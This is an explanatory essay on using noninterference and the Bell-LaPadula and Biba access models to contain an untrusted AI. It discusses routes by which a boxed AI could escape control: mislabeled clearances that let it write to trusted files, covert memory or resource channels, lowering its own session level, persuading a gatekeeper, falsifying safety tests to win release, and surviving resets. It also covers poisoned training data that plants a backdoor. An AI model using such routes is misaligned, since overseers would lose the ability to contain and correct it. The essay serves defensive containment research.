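# Integrity and confidentiality readings of noninterference for AI containment

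## Noninterference: one definition, two readings

Noninterference is a formal property of computer systems. It holds when the inputs of one party, the source, have no effect on a given set of outputs, the sink. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the property for shared systems in which some users hold secrets that others must not learn. Much of the later literature treats it as a way to keep secrets from the public.

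Noninterference can also be applied to AI containment. Suppose an untrusted AI runs in a box, meaning the hardware, software and procedures that limit its interaction with the outside world to chosen channels. Tests show only how the AI behaved during testing, so the people responsible for the box would prefer a theorem that the AI cannot affect the outside world, however capable it is. Noninterference has the right form for such a theorem, with the AI as the source and the outside world as the sink.

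Theorems of roughly this kind now exist for AI agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments that agents cannot break, includes an isolation lemma under which nothing an agent does changes three quantities that the rest of the proof relies on. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) concerns an agent framework, the layer of software that turns a model's outputs into actions. It represents the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action the interface allows, and proves that every effect the framework emits complies with a stated policy. The theorem holds for any AI, assuming that all its effects pass through that interface. It does not cover faults in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware. It is also not a noninterference theorem, and the exact definition of noninterference is needed to see why.

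### The state machine and the purge test

Goguen and Meseguer define noninterference without mentioning secrecy or trust. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. A user can be a process, and Goguen and Meseguer meant the approach to fit systems with manual parts too, which suits a box that consists partly of rules for its staff.

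Their model of a system is a state machine. It has sets of users, states, commands and outputs, a starting state, and two functions. The function *do*(*s*, *u*, *c*) gives the next state when user *u* issues command *c* in state *s*. The function *out*(*s*, *u*) gives what *u* sees in state *s*, for instance the contents of a screen. A history of the machine is a list of (user, command) pairs, and the two functions determine everything else.

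Purging a group from such a list means removing every pair that belongs to a member of the group and keeping the rest in order. The source group does not interfere with the sink group if, for every possible list, each member of the sink group sees the same output after the full list as after the list purged of the source group. A finer version removes only certain commands by the source group, so a policy can forbid interference through some commands and allow it through others.

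To illustrate the test, suppose a toy machine lets users *p* and *q* add entries to a store and see only the count of their own entries. The source is *p* and the sink is what *q* sees. The table shows the same list of four commands run on two versions of the machine, one with unlimited storage and one that can store at most three entries in total. Each state gives *p*'s count, then *q*'s.

| Command | Unlimited store | Store of three |
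|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| *p* adds | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| *q* adds | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| *p* adds | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| *q* adds | (2, 2) | (2, 1), store full |

Purging *p* leaves the list "*q* adds, *q* adds", after which *q* sees 2 in either version. With unlimited room, *q* also sees 2 after the full list, so the list passes the test. With the small store, *q* sees 1 after the full list, so the test fails. Yet *p* never sent anything to *q*, and *q* cannot read *p*'s entries. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of the field, lists this mechanism as a resource exhaustion channel, in which filling a finite shared resource carries the signal. One could describe the failure as a leak of *p*'s activity to *q* or as damage that *p* did to *q*'s work, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

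Checking one list of commands proves little, and nobody can check them all. A standard way to prove noninterference is to find an unwinding relation. *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) defines this for a source and a sink as an equivalence relation between states that meets three conditions: equivalent states look the same to the sink; a source command always leads to a state equivalent to the one before it; and a sink command, issued in two equivalent states, leads to two equivalent states. Noninterference then follows by induction on the length of the list. For the unlimited store, the relation "same count for *q*" works. For the store of three, it fails the last condition. The states (2, 1) and (0, 1) have the same count for *q*, but a further entry by *q* leads to (2, 1) from the first and (0, 2) from the second.

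This model treats the AI as a user outside the machine, so the proof assumes nothing about it. The test covers every list of commands, and therefore every strategy, including those that choose commands at random. Only the machine has to be deterministic. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* uses something close to the purged list. It examines what a tool and its services can do when the agent cannot act directly, then uses the isolation lemma to extend the result to every agent.

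Under this strict definition, a sink that passes the test sees exactly what it would have seen if the source had never issued a command. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands to create, write, modify and delete the file do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist.

Noninterference is also a requirement on the model alone. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the function *out* captures all the information the system gives to its users. They note that users can presumably get information in other ways, but do not try to describe them. A side channel is an unintended path for information, such as timing, heat or power use. Noninterference can rule out a side channel if the modeler includes the timing or heat among the outputs, as the Purdue University lecture notes *Non-interference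 and Non-deducability* point out, but including it does not make the channel any easier to stop.

### The function form, and why one run is not enough

For a program that takes its inputs once and then halts, the machine shrinks to a function. Write

*f*(*a*, *b*) = (*c*, *d*),

where *a* is everything the source supplies, *b* is everything anyone else supplies, *c* is what goes back to the source's side, and *d* is the sink. Noninterference from *a* to *d* is the condition that for every *b*, and for every two values *a* and *a*′, the results *f*(*a*, *b*) and *f*(*a*′, *b*) have the same *d*. The condition places no limit on *c*, or on how *d* varies with *b*. Where the purge test compares each run with one in which the source was idle, the function form compares any two runs with the same *b*. The two agree, since runs that both match the idle run also match each other.

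On either reading, the definition relates one run to another. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory on this feature. Some security policies are properties of single runs. One of their examples forbids a system to write to the network after reading from a file, and the log of one run is enough to check whether that run broke the rule. Noninterference cannot be checked from a single log, because whether *d* = 7 indicates a violation depends on what *d* would have been under a different *a*. For the same reason, the notes from Purdue University conclude that a monitor which watches a program and halts it at the first illegal action cannot enforce noninterference.

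Moon and Varshney's theorem differs from noninterference because its policy is a condition on each step of a run, covering the state before, the action, the effect and the state after. Such a policy might let an AI send mail only to one approved address. Every message the AI sends there complies, and the recipient reads whatever the AI chose to write, so the source (the AI) has changed the sink (the recipient) without breaking any rule. The guarantee is still useful against deleted files or stolen model weights, and Moon and Varshney expressly leave truthfulness and deception out of its scope. But it limits the kinds of effect an AI can have, whereas noninterference would require that the AI have no effect on the sink.

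Engineers usually prove properties of a loose design and then fill in the details. Properties of single runs still hold after this step, but properties that compare runs, such as noninterference, may not. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the bit is, so the design satisfies a policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A programmer then builds a version that always outputs the bit. The design allows this, but it violates the policy. The same can happen with a bit that an AI chooses, so a proof about the design of a box need not hold for the box built from it, unless the design has settled every choice that could come to depend on the AI.

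### Three short programs

Take *a* to be a number from the source, either 0 or 1, and *d* the sink.

1. `d := a`
2. `if a = 1 then d := 1 else d := 0`
3. `if a > 0 then d := b + b else d := 2 * b`

The direct copy fails at once, since *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 give different values of *d*.

Program 2 has the same result as the direct copy, even though each branch only assigns a constant. A tool that tracked only where data goes would find nothing wrong. Sabelfeld and Myers call such a flow, which passes through a program's control structure, implicit. They also consider a harder variant, in which *d* starts at 0 and the program has no `else` branch that does anything. When *a* is 0, the program leaves *d* unchanged, and an observer who finds *d* still at 0 learns that *a* is 0. A check that fires only when an assignment occurs will miss this flow, because it happens through an assignment that does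 not take place. A boxed AI can therefore influence a trusted program without getting any of its own text into it, as long as the AI can decide whether the program acts. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) makes a related point about programming languages, that a function whose type requires a trusted argument may still be open to untrusted influence through indirect flows from the surrounding context.

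Program 3, adapted from Purdue University's notes, branches on *a* but still passes because both branches compute twice *b*, so *d* is the same for every *a*. Another function in those notes, `x*y/x`, returns *y* for every *x* except zero, where the division fails. It passes only if a crash is not observable at the sink.

Automatic checkers often still reject Program 3. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* had already proposed a check, simple enough to add to most existing compilers, that could prove that supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. The type system that Sabelfeld and Myers present labels every variable and forbids any assignment to the sink inside a branch that depends on the source, so it correctly rejects Program 2 but also rejects Program 3. *Wanilla* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025) presents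 an analyser for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers run. The analyser tracks actual values, so it can accept some of these programs. In one example, a program checks whether a message carries a secret session number, overwrites the number with zeros if it does, and then passes its whole memory to an untrusted logging component. Whether the program overwrites anything depends on the secret, but the logger receives zeros there in every run. A rejection by a cautious checker therefore means only that the checker found no proof of noninterference.

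### Reading the formula twice

The definition so far leaves open which party is the adversary. The source could be an honest official with secrets and the sink a spy, or the source could be a saboteur and the sink the victim.

| | Confidentiality reading | Integrity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Holds the secrets | Is the untrusted adversary |
| Sink | Is what the adversary observes | Is what needs protection |
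| Who is the adversary | Whoever watches the sink | Whoever controls the source |
| Who or what is protected | The source's secrets | The sink's outputs |
| What a violation looks like | The adversary learns something about a secret | The adversary changes a trusted output |

Scherer and colleagues use one formula for both the confidentiality and integrity readings. If two inputs have the same low part, their outputs must also have the same low part. "Low" means public or trusted data, and "high" means secret or untrusted data. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) likewise presents noninterference as a single result, that public and trusted output cannot depend on secret or untrustworthy information.

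The session number illustrated the confidentiality reading. For the integrity reading, Scherer and colleagues use a board game. A function receives two coordinates and a character from an untrusted player and writes the character into a board of 64 squares. It checks that both coordinates are less than 8, but not that they are at least 0. A negative coordinate can reach memory outside the board, where the program keeps a string that it later passes to a privileged function, so the player can rewrite an instruction that the program treats as its own. Two runs that differ only in the player's move can then differ in what the privileged function receives. This violates the same equation in the same way, even though no secret is involved and the player learns nothing. Declaring the coordinates as unsigned numbers fixes the bug.

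Both readings forbid flow from source to sink, but they protect different ends. In the confidentiality reading, the source holds a secret and the adversary watches the sink. An untrusted AI is instead an adversary acting at the source, so the owner of a box wants the integrity reading, which protects the sink. The same proof serves both readings because it covers every value of *a*, including values chosen by a hostile AI.

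Both readings use a common ordering of labels. Denning (1976) arranged security classes in a lattice, which determines whether information may move from one class to another. Here, the flow order runs from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted. Sabelfeld and Myers record that Biba first observed the second ordering, which is the dual of the first. Public facts may go into a secret file, and trusted data may go to an untrusted program, but information may not flow in the opposite direction.

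Boxing an AI involves both outward flow, from the AI to the world, and inward flow, from the world to the AI. Goguen and Meseguer count a group as isolated only if it does not interfere with the others and they do not interfere with it. Each condition is a separate assertion and needs its own proof.

Hardly any useful system satisfies strict noninterference everywhere. A login program must respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so its output depends on the secret. According to the notes from Purdue University, practical systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate exception that makes chosen secret information public. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, a deliberate exception that lets a system treat chosen untrusted data as trusted. A boxed AI with an operator (the person or trusted program that sends it questions and receives its answers) needs endorsement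 if anyone is to rely on its answers, because an answer the AI could not affect would be useless.

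## Biba's dual and the label an AI should carry

To prove that a boxed AI does not interfere with the world, someone must first label the AI and everything around it. Two sets of access rules from the 1970s show what such labels do and how easy it is to choose the wrong one. Both describe a computer as a collection of objects, such as files, and subjects, which are running programs. Every subject and object has a level, and these levels determine which subjects may read or write which objects.

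### The two sets of rules

Bell and LaPadula wrote their rules for military computers, where information is unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates them precisely. A program may read only objects at or below its own level, and may write only to objects at or above it. The writing rule, known as the star-property, prevents a program working at the secret level from putting anything into an unclassified file.

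These rules deal with disclosure. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the United States Air Force, Biba (1977) looked for rules that would deal with sabotage. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, but the military's logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it. No security level achieves this. If the database is unclassified, every unclassified program may write to it. If it is secret, unclassified programs can no longer read it but may still write to it, because the rules let information move to a higher level.

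Biba therefore added a second scale. An object's integrity level depends on how much damage sabotaging it could do, and a program's integrity level reflects how trustworthy its user is. He proposed several policies for this scale and called one of them, strict integrity, the "dual" of the security policy. In the table, *c* is a confidentiality level, *i* an integrity level, *s* a subject and *o* an object.

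| Action | Bell-LaPadula allows it only if | Strict integrity allows it only if |
|---|---|---|
| *s* reads *o* | *c*(*o*) ≤ *c*(*s*) | *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*) |
| *s* writes *o* | *c*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*o*) | *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*) |
| *s* calls another subject *t* | *c*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*t*) | *i*(*t*) ≤ *i*(*s*) |

Reading moves information from the object to the subject, and writing moves it from the subject to the object. Biba treats a call as a kind of writing because being called affects what the called program does next. Information therefore moves only from lower to higher levels under Bell-LaPadula, and only from higher to lower levels under strict integrity. Reversing every ≤ in one column gives the other column. The last row is a severe restriction for AI agents because it bars an untrusted AI from even calling a trusted tool, whatever the tool would have done with the request.

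Biba's proof that the rules work is short. Suppose information travels from a first file to a last one through a chain of programs, each of which reads one file and writes the next. The two rules give, at every link,

*i*(file written) ≤ *i*(program) ≤ *i*(file read).

The integrity level can therefore only fall or stay the same along the chain, so nothing in an untrusted file can reach a trusted one. The only fact about integrity that the proof uses is that the levels are ordered. Replacing *i* with *c* and ≤ with ≥ gives a proof that nothing in a secret file can reach a public one.

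Biba distinguishes direct attacks, which he compares to assault with a knife, from indirect ones, which he compares to assault with poisoned food. A program can damage a trusted file directly by writing to it, or indirectly by producing something harmful that a trusted program later reads. Strict integrity stops direct attacks with its ban on writing and indirect ones with its ban on reading. Biba's other policies handle indirect attacks differently. Under the ring policy, a trusted program may read anything but must check that it is sound. Under the low-water mark policy, the program may also read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Biba found that this last policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lose access to files it needed and recover only by starting again. If a trusted program tries to open a file that a boxed AI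 wrote, strict integrity blocks the read, the low-water mark policy allows it but lowers the program's level, and the ring policy allows it and relies on the program to check the file. Only the ring policy lets the AI's text affect trusted files.

### What the duality does and does not give

Noninterference has the same symmetry as the access rules, and *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, likewise uses one formula for both readings. If someone has proved that a system's secret inputs do not affect its public outputs, replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" throughout the labels and the proof gives a proof that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted outputs. The reverse substitution turns any integrity proof into a confidentiality proof. Every step still holds because the property depends only on which inputs must not affect which outputs.

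The correspondence is also quantitative. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider make this substitution in an existing measure of leaked secrets. The result is a measure of contamination, the amount of information about untrusted inputs that trusted outputs contain.

The substitution relabels the same system. It does not show that a system that keeps secrets also resists sabotage under its existing labels, and the transport database is a counterexample. Li and colleagues also warn that the dual property is a weak guarantee when the program is untrusted.

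Someone building a box for an AI can therefore use software made to protect secrets to protect integrity, without modifying it. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, finds no fundamental difference between the confidentiality and integrity models. A system that supports one can support the other if its administrators remap the labels correctly. Biba's theorem guarantees protection only to the extent that the levels have been assigned properly.

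### "Uncleared" and "untrusted"

Suppose a laboratory runs a new AI on a computer that enforces only the Bell-LaPadula rules. The security officer does not trust the AI and so gives it no clearance, which places it at the public level. The AI cannot read anything secret, but it may write to every object on the machine, because the writing rule requires only that an object's level be at least as high as the AI's, and public is the lowest level.

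The officer has confused two labels that both sound low. "Uncleared" means low confidentiality, which is the bottom of the flow order, so information may flow from there to anywhere. "Untrusted" means low integrity, which is the top of the flow order, so information may not flow from there to anything trusted. The table lists the four labels an AI can have if the designer uses one scale at a time and gives the world the opposite label.

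| Label on the AI | Label on the world | AI's place in the flow order | Forbidden flow | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidentiality (public, "uncleared") | Secret | Bottom | Inward | Outward |
| High confidentiality (secret, "cleared") | Public | Top | Outward | Inward |
| Low integrity (untrusted) | Trusted | Top | Outward | Inward |
| High integrity (trusted) | Untrusted | Bottom | Inward | Outward |

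Under Bell-LaPadula, an uncleared AI can write as freely as an AI the designer has declared fully trustworthy under Biba, and an AI cleared for secrets is under the same restrictions as an untrusted one. To keep a suspect AI from affecting the world on a Bell-LaPadula machine, a security officer would therefore have to give it a high clearance.

That sounds wrong because, for people, clearance and trust go together. Landwehr (1981) explains in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* that a higher clearance reflects greater trust and requires a more extensive background investigation. Biba relied on the same connection when he suggested that a person's security level could guide the choice of integrity level. He thought that someone trusted not to divulge information was unlikely to alter it maliciously, and that splitting a person's trustworthiness into two parts was impractical.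 This rule of thumb is reasonable for staff, but if an AI is labeled "secret" only to contain it, the rule would also give it a high integrity level, and with it permission to write to trusted files.

Sandhu calls it a "curious aspect" of the star-property that an unclassified program can write to a secret file and so damage or destroy it. Some systems use a stricter version, under which programs may write only at their own level. That would stop the uncleared AI from overwriting secret files, but not from influencing the programs that use them. The AI could still write a public file that a secret-level program then reads, because Bell-LaPadula permits reading down.

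The words "up" and "down" add to the confusion. The usual slogan for Biba's rules is "no read down, no write up", with trusted data at the top. Clarkson and Schneider describe the same model as prohibiting reading up and writing down, because they follow the flow order and put untrusted data at the top. Both versions forbid a trusted user to read untrusted data and an untrusted attacker to write trusted data. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Clarkson and Schneider switch to the other convention and say that the user who supplies trusted inputs has a high security level. Sandhu remarks that top and bottom are relative terms with no absolute significance. A specification for a box is safer if it avoids such terms and names the source and the sink.

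### Using both scales at once

Real boxes often need to protect both integrity and confidentiality. The AI should not corrupt the laboratory's files, and perhaps it should not learn what is in them either. Biba left open whether the two scales should use the same set of values, but a single label is not enough for both. Sandhu notes that if one level governed both, the two sets of rules would conflict, and a program could read or write only objects at exactly its own level.

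The solution is to give everything two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity, and to let information flow only where both allow it. Each label has two values, which makes four combinations. Information may flow from public-trusted, at the bottom, to any of the others, and from any of them to secret-untrusted, at the top. It may not flow in either direction between the middle two, secret-trusted and public-untrusted, because moving from the first to the second would violate confidentiality and moving back would violate integrity.

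The next table shows which flows the combined rules permit for a boxed AI. Each row is a label for the AI, and each column is a label for the part of the world it faces.

| AI's label | World: public, trusted | World: secret, trusted | World: public, untrusted | World: secret, untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | Both | Outward | Outward | Outward |
| Secret, trusted | Inward | Both | Neither | Outward |
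| Public, untrusted | Inward | Neither | Both | Outward |
| Secret, untrusted | Inward | Inward | Inward | Both |

Suppose a public, untrusted AI faces a secret, trusted world. Its integrity label blocks outward flow, because untrusted information may not enter trusted files. The confidentiality label alone would allow that flow, since public information may go into secret files. Inward flow is dangerous only to confidentiality, so the confidentiality label blocks it, while the integrity label would let trusted data go to an untrusted program. Together the two labels isolate the AI in Goguen and Meseguer's sense. Clarkson and Schneider mention in a footnote that flows from trusted to untrusted need not be prohibited, so a designer cannot use the integrity label to keep the AI ignorant.

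The officer's instinct to mark the AI low on everything was sound for a machine with separate confidentiality and integrity scales, but the officer mistakenly applied it to a machine with only one scale.

Things outside the box seldom all have the same label, and the other columns show how a designer can loosen the isolation selectively. The AI may read a public encyclopedia that the laboratory trusts, since its label can be public and trusted. A log of the AI's activity can be labelled secret and untrusted so that the AI may write to it, but no trusted program may then read the log. Sandhu describes a lattice that Lipner drew up for commercial data processing, with system programs at the bottom and the audit trail at the top. Every program can add to the audit trail, but only system managers can read it. Lipner's scales allow 192 labels, of which he used nine. Even so, he had to let some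 system-control programs write down, in breach of the star-property, to make the scheme fit the application.

### The Trojan horse argument

There is a good case that none of this needs an integrity scale. In the confidentiality reading, the adversary is usually at the sink, but military security also had to deal with hostile programs at the source.

Sandhu illustrates the threat with three users. Tom has a private file that he wants Dick but not Harry to read. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor works as Dick expects, but it also copies Tom's file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. A program like this, which does a useful job and secretly does something else, is a Trojan horse. Ordinary file permissions cannot stop it, because it runs with Dick's permissions.

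Tom and Dick now have secret clearances, and Harry has none. If Dick runs the editor at the secret level, it can read Tom's file, but anything it writes must be secret or higher, so Harry cannot read the output. If Dick runs the editor at the unclassified level, it cannot read Tom's file. This protection does not depend on the editor's code. Sandhu considers it impractical to require all software to be free of Trojan horses, so the rules have to hold against any program.

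An AI could take the editor's place. If we label the AI secret and the world public, the star-property forbids the AI to write to anything outside. A noninterference theorem for the system would then show that nothing the AI does affects the world, even if it is far more capable than Harry's editor and has accomplices waiting for a signal. On this view, Biba's scale is another notation for a problem Bell and LaPadula had already solved.

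The argument is mathematically correct because of the duality: secret and untrusted are both at the top of the flow order. But it relies on several premises that are easy to overlook when the AI is labeled "secret".

The label has to belong to the AI itself, regardless of what it has read. Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* observe that a program cannot leak a secret without reading it, but can introduce bad information without reading anything. Rushby records that an early version of the star-property compared only files, requiring any file a program could write to be classified at least as high as every file it could read. Under that version, an AI that had read only public files could write anywhere. Bell (1974) introduced the later version, which gives the program its own current level, in *Secure Computer Systems*. His stated reason was efficiency, since one comparison could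 replace a laborious check of every file the program had open. The Trojan horse argument for boxing an AI works only with the later version.

The AI must also be unable to change its level. In Bell's model a subject's current level can be lower than its clearance, and a rule allows subjects to change it. Sandhu describes a person with a secret clearance logging in as an unclassified user to write a public document. An AI with the same freedom could start a session at the public level and write to any file on the machine.

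Neither the AI nor anyone who handles its output can be exempt from the star-property. Bell and LaPadula exempt certain trusted subjects, but Bell insists that someone must first demonstrate that the subject will not leak. People do not have to pass such a test. According to Sandhu, the star-property applies to programs and not to human users, because a cleared person is assumed to put only unclassified information into an unclassified document. This assumption is plausible for secrets, since an official generally knows which facts are secret and can leave them out. It is much less plausible for influence. An official who has read the AI's output would have to write every later public letter exactly as if he had never read it, and he may have no idea what difference the reading made. This seems to be the weakest premise of the argument, because if anybody uses the boxed AI, somebody reads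 its output.

The theorem has to be about effects, and access rules alone do not guarantee anything about effects. Rushby notes that Bell and LaPadula define security through permissions inside the machine, and that their model rests on an unstated assumption that the hardware enforces those permissions. He contrasts it with a model by Feiertag, Levitt and Robinson, in which the actions of highly classified users must have no effect on what users of lower classification see. This definition is close to noninterference and is the one an AI box needs. A program can obey every access rule and still send signals, for example by varying how much memory it uses. Sandhu reports that such signals can carry several million bits per second if nobody limits them.

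Everything that needs protection from the AI must have a label to which the AI's label may not flow. An AI labelled "secret" may write to the laboratory's own secret files, because they are at the same level. The laboratory could prevent this with compartments, a military practice that Landwehr describes as adding subject-matter restrictions to a level, as in "SECRET, NUCLEAR". It could create a compartment called BOX and put only the AI and its working files in it. A program labelled "secret, BOX" may not write to a file labelled "secret", because the file lacks the compartment. The program may still read that file, but Bell-LaPadula only sets an upper limit on access, so the owner can refuse permission for other reasons.

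If the laboratory also wants to stop the AI from reading the secret files, it can label the AI "public, BOX", which prevents it from either reading or writing them. Two levels and one compartment again give four labels, which have the same flow order as the four-point lattice, with BOX in place of "untrusted". The confidentiality reading can therefore describe a complete box, but only if the designer adds a label to mark what the AI may have influenced.

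## Which flows an AI box must stop

Before labeling an AI and its surroundings, people have to decide which flows would do harm. They may want a box to prevent at least four things: the AI influencing the world, the AI learning certain facts, thieves copying its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), and outsiders tampering with it. A box that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

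### Four aims and two directions

Each worry gives the box an aim, with its own source and sink.

| Aim | Source | Sink | Direction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence: the AI must not affect the world | The AI's actions | Whatever outside needs protection | Outward | Integrity |
| No learning: the AI must not find out certain facts | The facts | What the AI receives | Inward | Confidentiality |
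| No theft: nobody may copy the weights | The weights | What outsiders receive | Outward | Confidentiality |
| No tampering: outsiders must not alter the AI | The outsiders' actions | The AI's weights, data and software | Inward | Integrity |

The aims of no influence (integrity) and no theft (confidentiality) both forbid outward flow, while no tampering (integrity) and no learning (confidentiality) both forbid inward flow. A designer who promises that nothing gets out of a box could mean to protect the world from the AI or the AI's weights from the world. An untrusted AI and secret weights are both at the top of the flow order, so a perfect wall would contain both, but most real walls have gaps.

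Suppose a laboratory lets its AI send email but limits the traffic so severely that sending out the weights would take years. The limit makes stealing the weights by email impractical, but it does little to limit the AI's influence, because one short message can place an order or mislead an official. Conversely, if a technician walks out with a disk that holds the weights, a theorem that the AI's actions never affect the world would still be true, because the AI did nothing.

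An inward flow can also violate integrity without violating confidentiality, or the reverse. A forged encyclopedia article reveals no secret, but it may be an attempt to tamper with an AI that learns from it. A genuine personnel file may contain information the AI should not have, even though nobody has tampered with it.

The word "integrity" is also confusing because Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use it for AI systems that are free from secret or unauthorized modifications. They cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In that attack, the source is whoever wrote the documents and the sink is the model, whereas the AI is the source when a box is meant to prevent influence. An AI that nobody has tampered with can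 still be dangerous if its ordinary training made it so.

Tampering can also be a step towards influence. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, foreign operatives poison the training data of a coding agent, which then puts security flaws into its users' software. The attack needs two flows, one from the operatives to the AI and one from the AI to the world. Blocking either one stops the attack, so a designer who cannot keep bad data away from an AI may still be able to check what the AI does with it.

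### How the confidentiality reading reached AI

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) concerns a customer who gives private data to an untrusted service program, whose owner might like to see the data. The problem is to keep the service from passing the data to anyone except the customer. Lampson pointed out that even the bill for the work could carry information to the owner.

Lampson's problem resembles boxing an AI, since the suspect is a program that does useful work. But the source in Lampson's problem is the customer's data, and the aim is to keep that data secret. A service that sent its owner the same message every day, whatever the customer's data, would leak none of it, so an AI that sent the same harmful order every day would pass the same test. Lampson also considered total isolation, under which the service may not call any other program. That would block the harmful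 order too, but it is stricter than secrecy requires.

Yampolskiy (2012) applied the idea to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity*. He defined the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, by legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge has approved the exchange. This is broader than Lampson's problem because the AI itself is now the source and "exchange" covers both directions. Yet the title still refers to leaks, and later work kept mixing the two readings. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) want a container that offers some protection against information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks from within. Leakage concerns confidentiality, while social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security) and cyberattacks are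 forms of influence.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defines a "contained machine" by two conditions, crediting both Lampson and Yampolskiy for the definition. The machine must not leak classified information through the way it computes, and its outputs must not contain such information or lead to its leaking. Fox uses "classified" to mean what Bostrom calls information hazards, true information whose spread may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, rather than government secrets. Formally, Fox assumes a set of classified strings and a set of unclassified ones, and a contained machine may output only unclassified strings.

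Under this definition, a machine that answers every question about the dose of a medicine with ten times the correct amount counts as contained, although its answers could kill people. An information hazard is by definition true, and these answers are false, so no classified information leaves the machine.

Classifying every string that harms someone would cover the wrong doses, but it abandons the confidentiality reading, because it sorts strings by what they do to people rather than by what they reveal. Fox reports that Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) classified strings this way, so that for them a contained machine is one that does not harm humans. Sorting strings in advance would still not be enough, because "yes" can be a harmless answer to one question and a deadly answer to another.

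Fox also concedes that an intelligent machine using only unclassified information could conceivably persuade a human to reprogram it so that it was no longer contained. He mentions five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried, over a chat window, to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him, succeeding in three. Five role-plays between people are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that text can persuade a gatekeeper without revealing any secret. Fox's definition could exclude a machine that did this if the persuasion led to a leak of classified information, but it would not apply if the persuasion led to some other harm.

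An adapted example from Fox shows the opposite case, in which a machine's output is classified but harmless. Fox describes a machine that accepts only unclassified strings and returns each one unchanged, and this machine is contained. If it also accepted classified strings, someone could type in a dangerous formula and get the same formula back. The machine would then no longer be contained by Fox's definition, because one of its outputs would be classified, even though the person who saw that output already knew the formula.

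Noninterference with the AI as the source gives the opposite result in both cases. The wrong dose fails the test because it depends on what the AI chose to answer. If the box forces the AI to return its input unchanged, the output depends only on what the person typed, so it passes. But an AI that chose to give correct doses would also fail.

Fox mainly asks whether an algorithm could decide, for every possible machine, whether it is contained. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that none could, relying on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any nontrivial property of their input-output behavior. Fox replies that containment also depends on how a machine computes. A machine might write a classified string in its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory could read the string. Rice's theorem therefore does not settle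 whether such an algorithm exists. The builder of a box does not need to answer that question, because a proof of noninterference is about the box and assumes nothing about the AI.

### Which part of the world to protect

An AI that nobody wants to use is easy to keep from influencing the world. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a companion essay to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests burying the computers under a dozen meters of concrete, which would make the AI "safe, but useless". The essay then supposes that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who is to build the technology it invents. Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, so in effect the AI can act through her, even without tricking her. Any channel that lets the AI do something useful also lets it influence the world.

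This is a strong argument against expecting a useful AI to satisfy strict noninterference towards everybody. It is weaker against a box that protects only part of the world, because a designer can allow flows to some sinks and still block flows to others. For example, Alice may need the AI's designs, but she does not need the AI to change the software that monitors it.

Some of these sinks are inside the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues argue that an air gap, which disconnects the AI's computers from the internet, is not enough because it does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. An AI that falsified its safety tests could persuade the laboratory to release it without sending a message over a network.

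*The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists conditions that a container for an artificial general intelligence should enforce. They include accurate log files, reliable tripwires (alarms for dangerous behavior), reproducible execution and secure reset. Several of these are noninterference claims in which the sink, the part of the system that must not be influenced, is small.

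Secure reset means that nothing the AI did before the reset affects the machine afterwards. This is hard to achieve in practice, and the slides give examples of malicious software that survives in graphics processors, USB devices and hard-disk controllers. Strict noninterference is still the right goal, because an old run should not influence a new one. It is also the right goal for the tripwires' code and settings. Reproducible execution concerns flows into the box, and requires that only inputs the developers have recorded can affect a run.

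Noninterference from the AI to a log of its activity is the wrong requirement, because an accurate log has to depend on what the AI does. The AI should be able to affect it only by taking the actions that the log records, and should not be able to delete or rewrite entries. This rule restricts how the AI may affect the log, like the rules for single steps that Moon and Varshney enforce.

### The case for limiting inward flow

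If the only aim is to protect the world, inward flow is harmless in itself. An AI that cannot affect the outside world could know everything about it and do no damage. Keeping an AI ignorant therefore helps only if the outward channel is at least slightly open.

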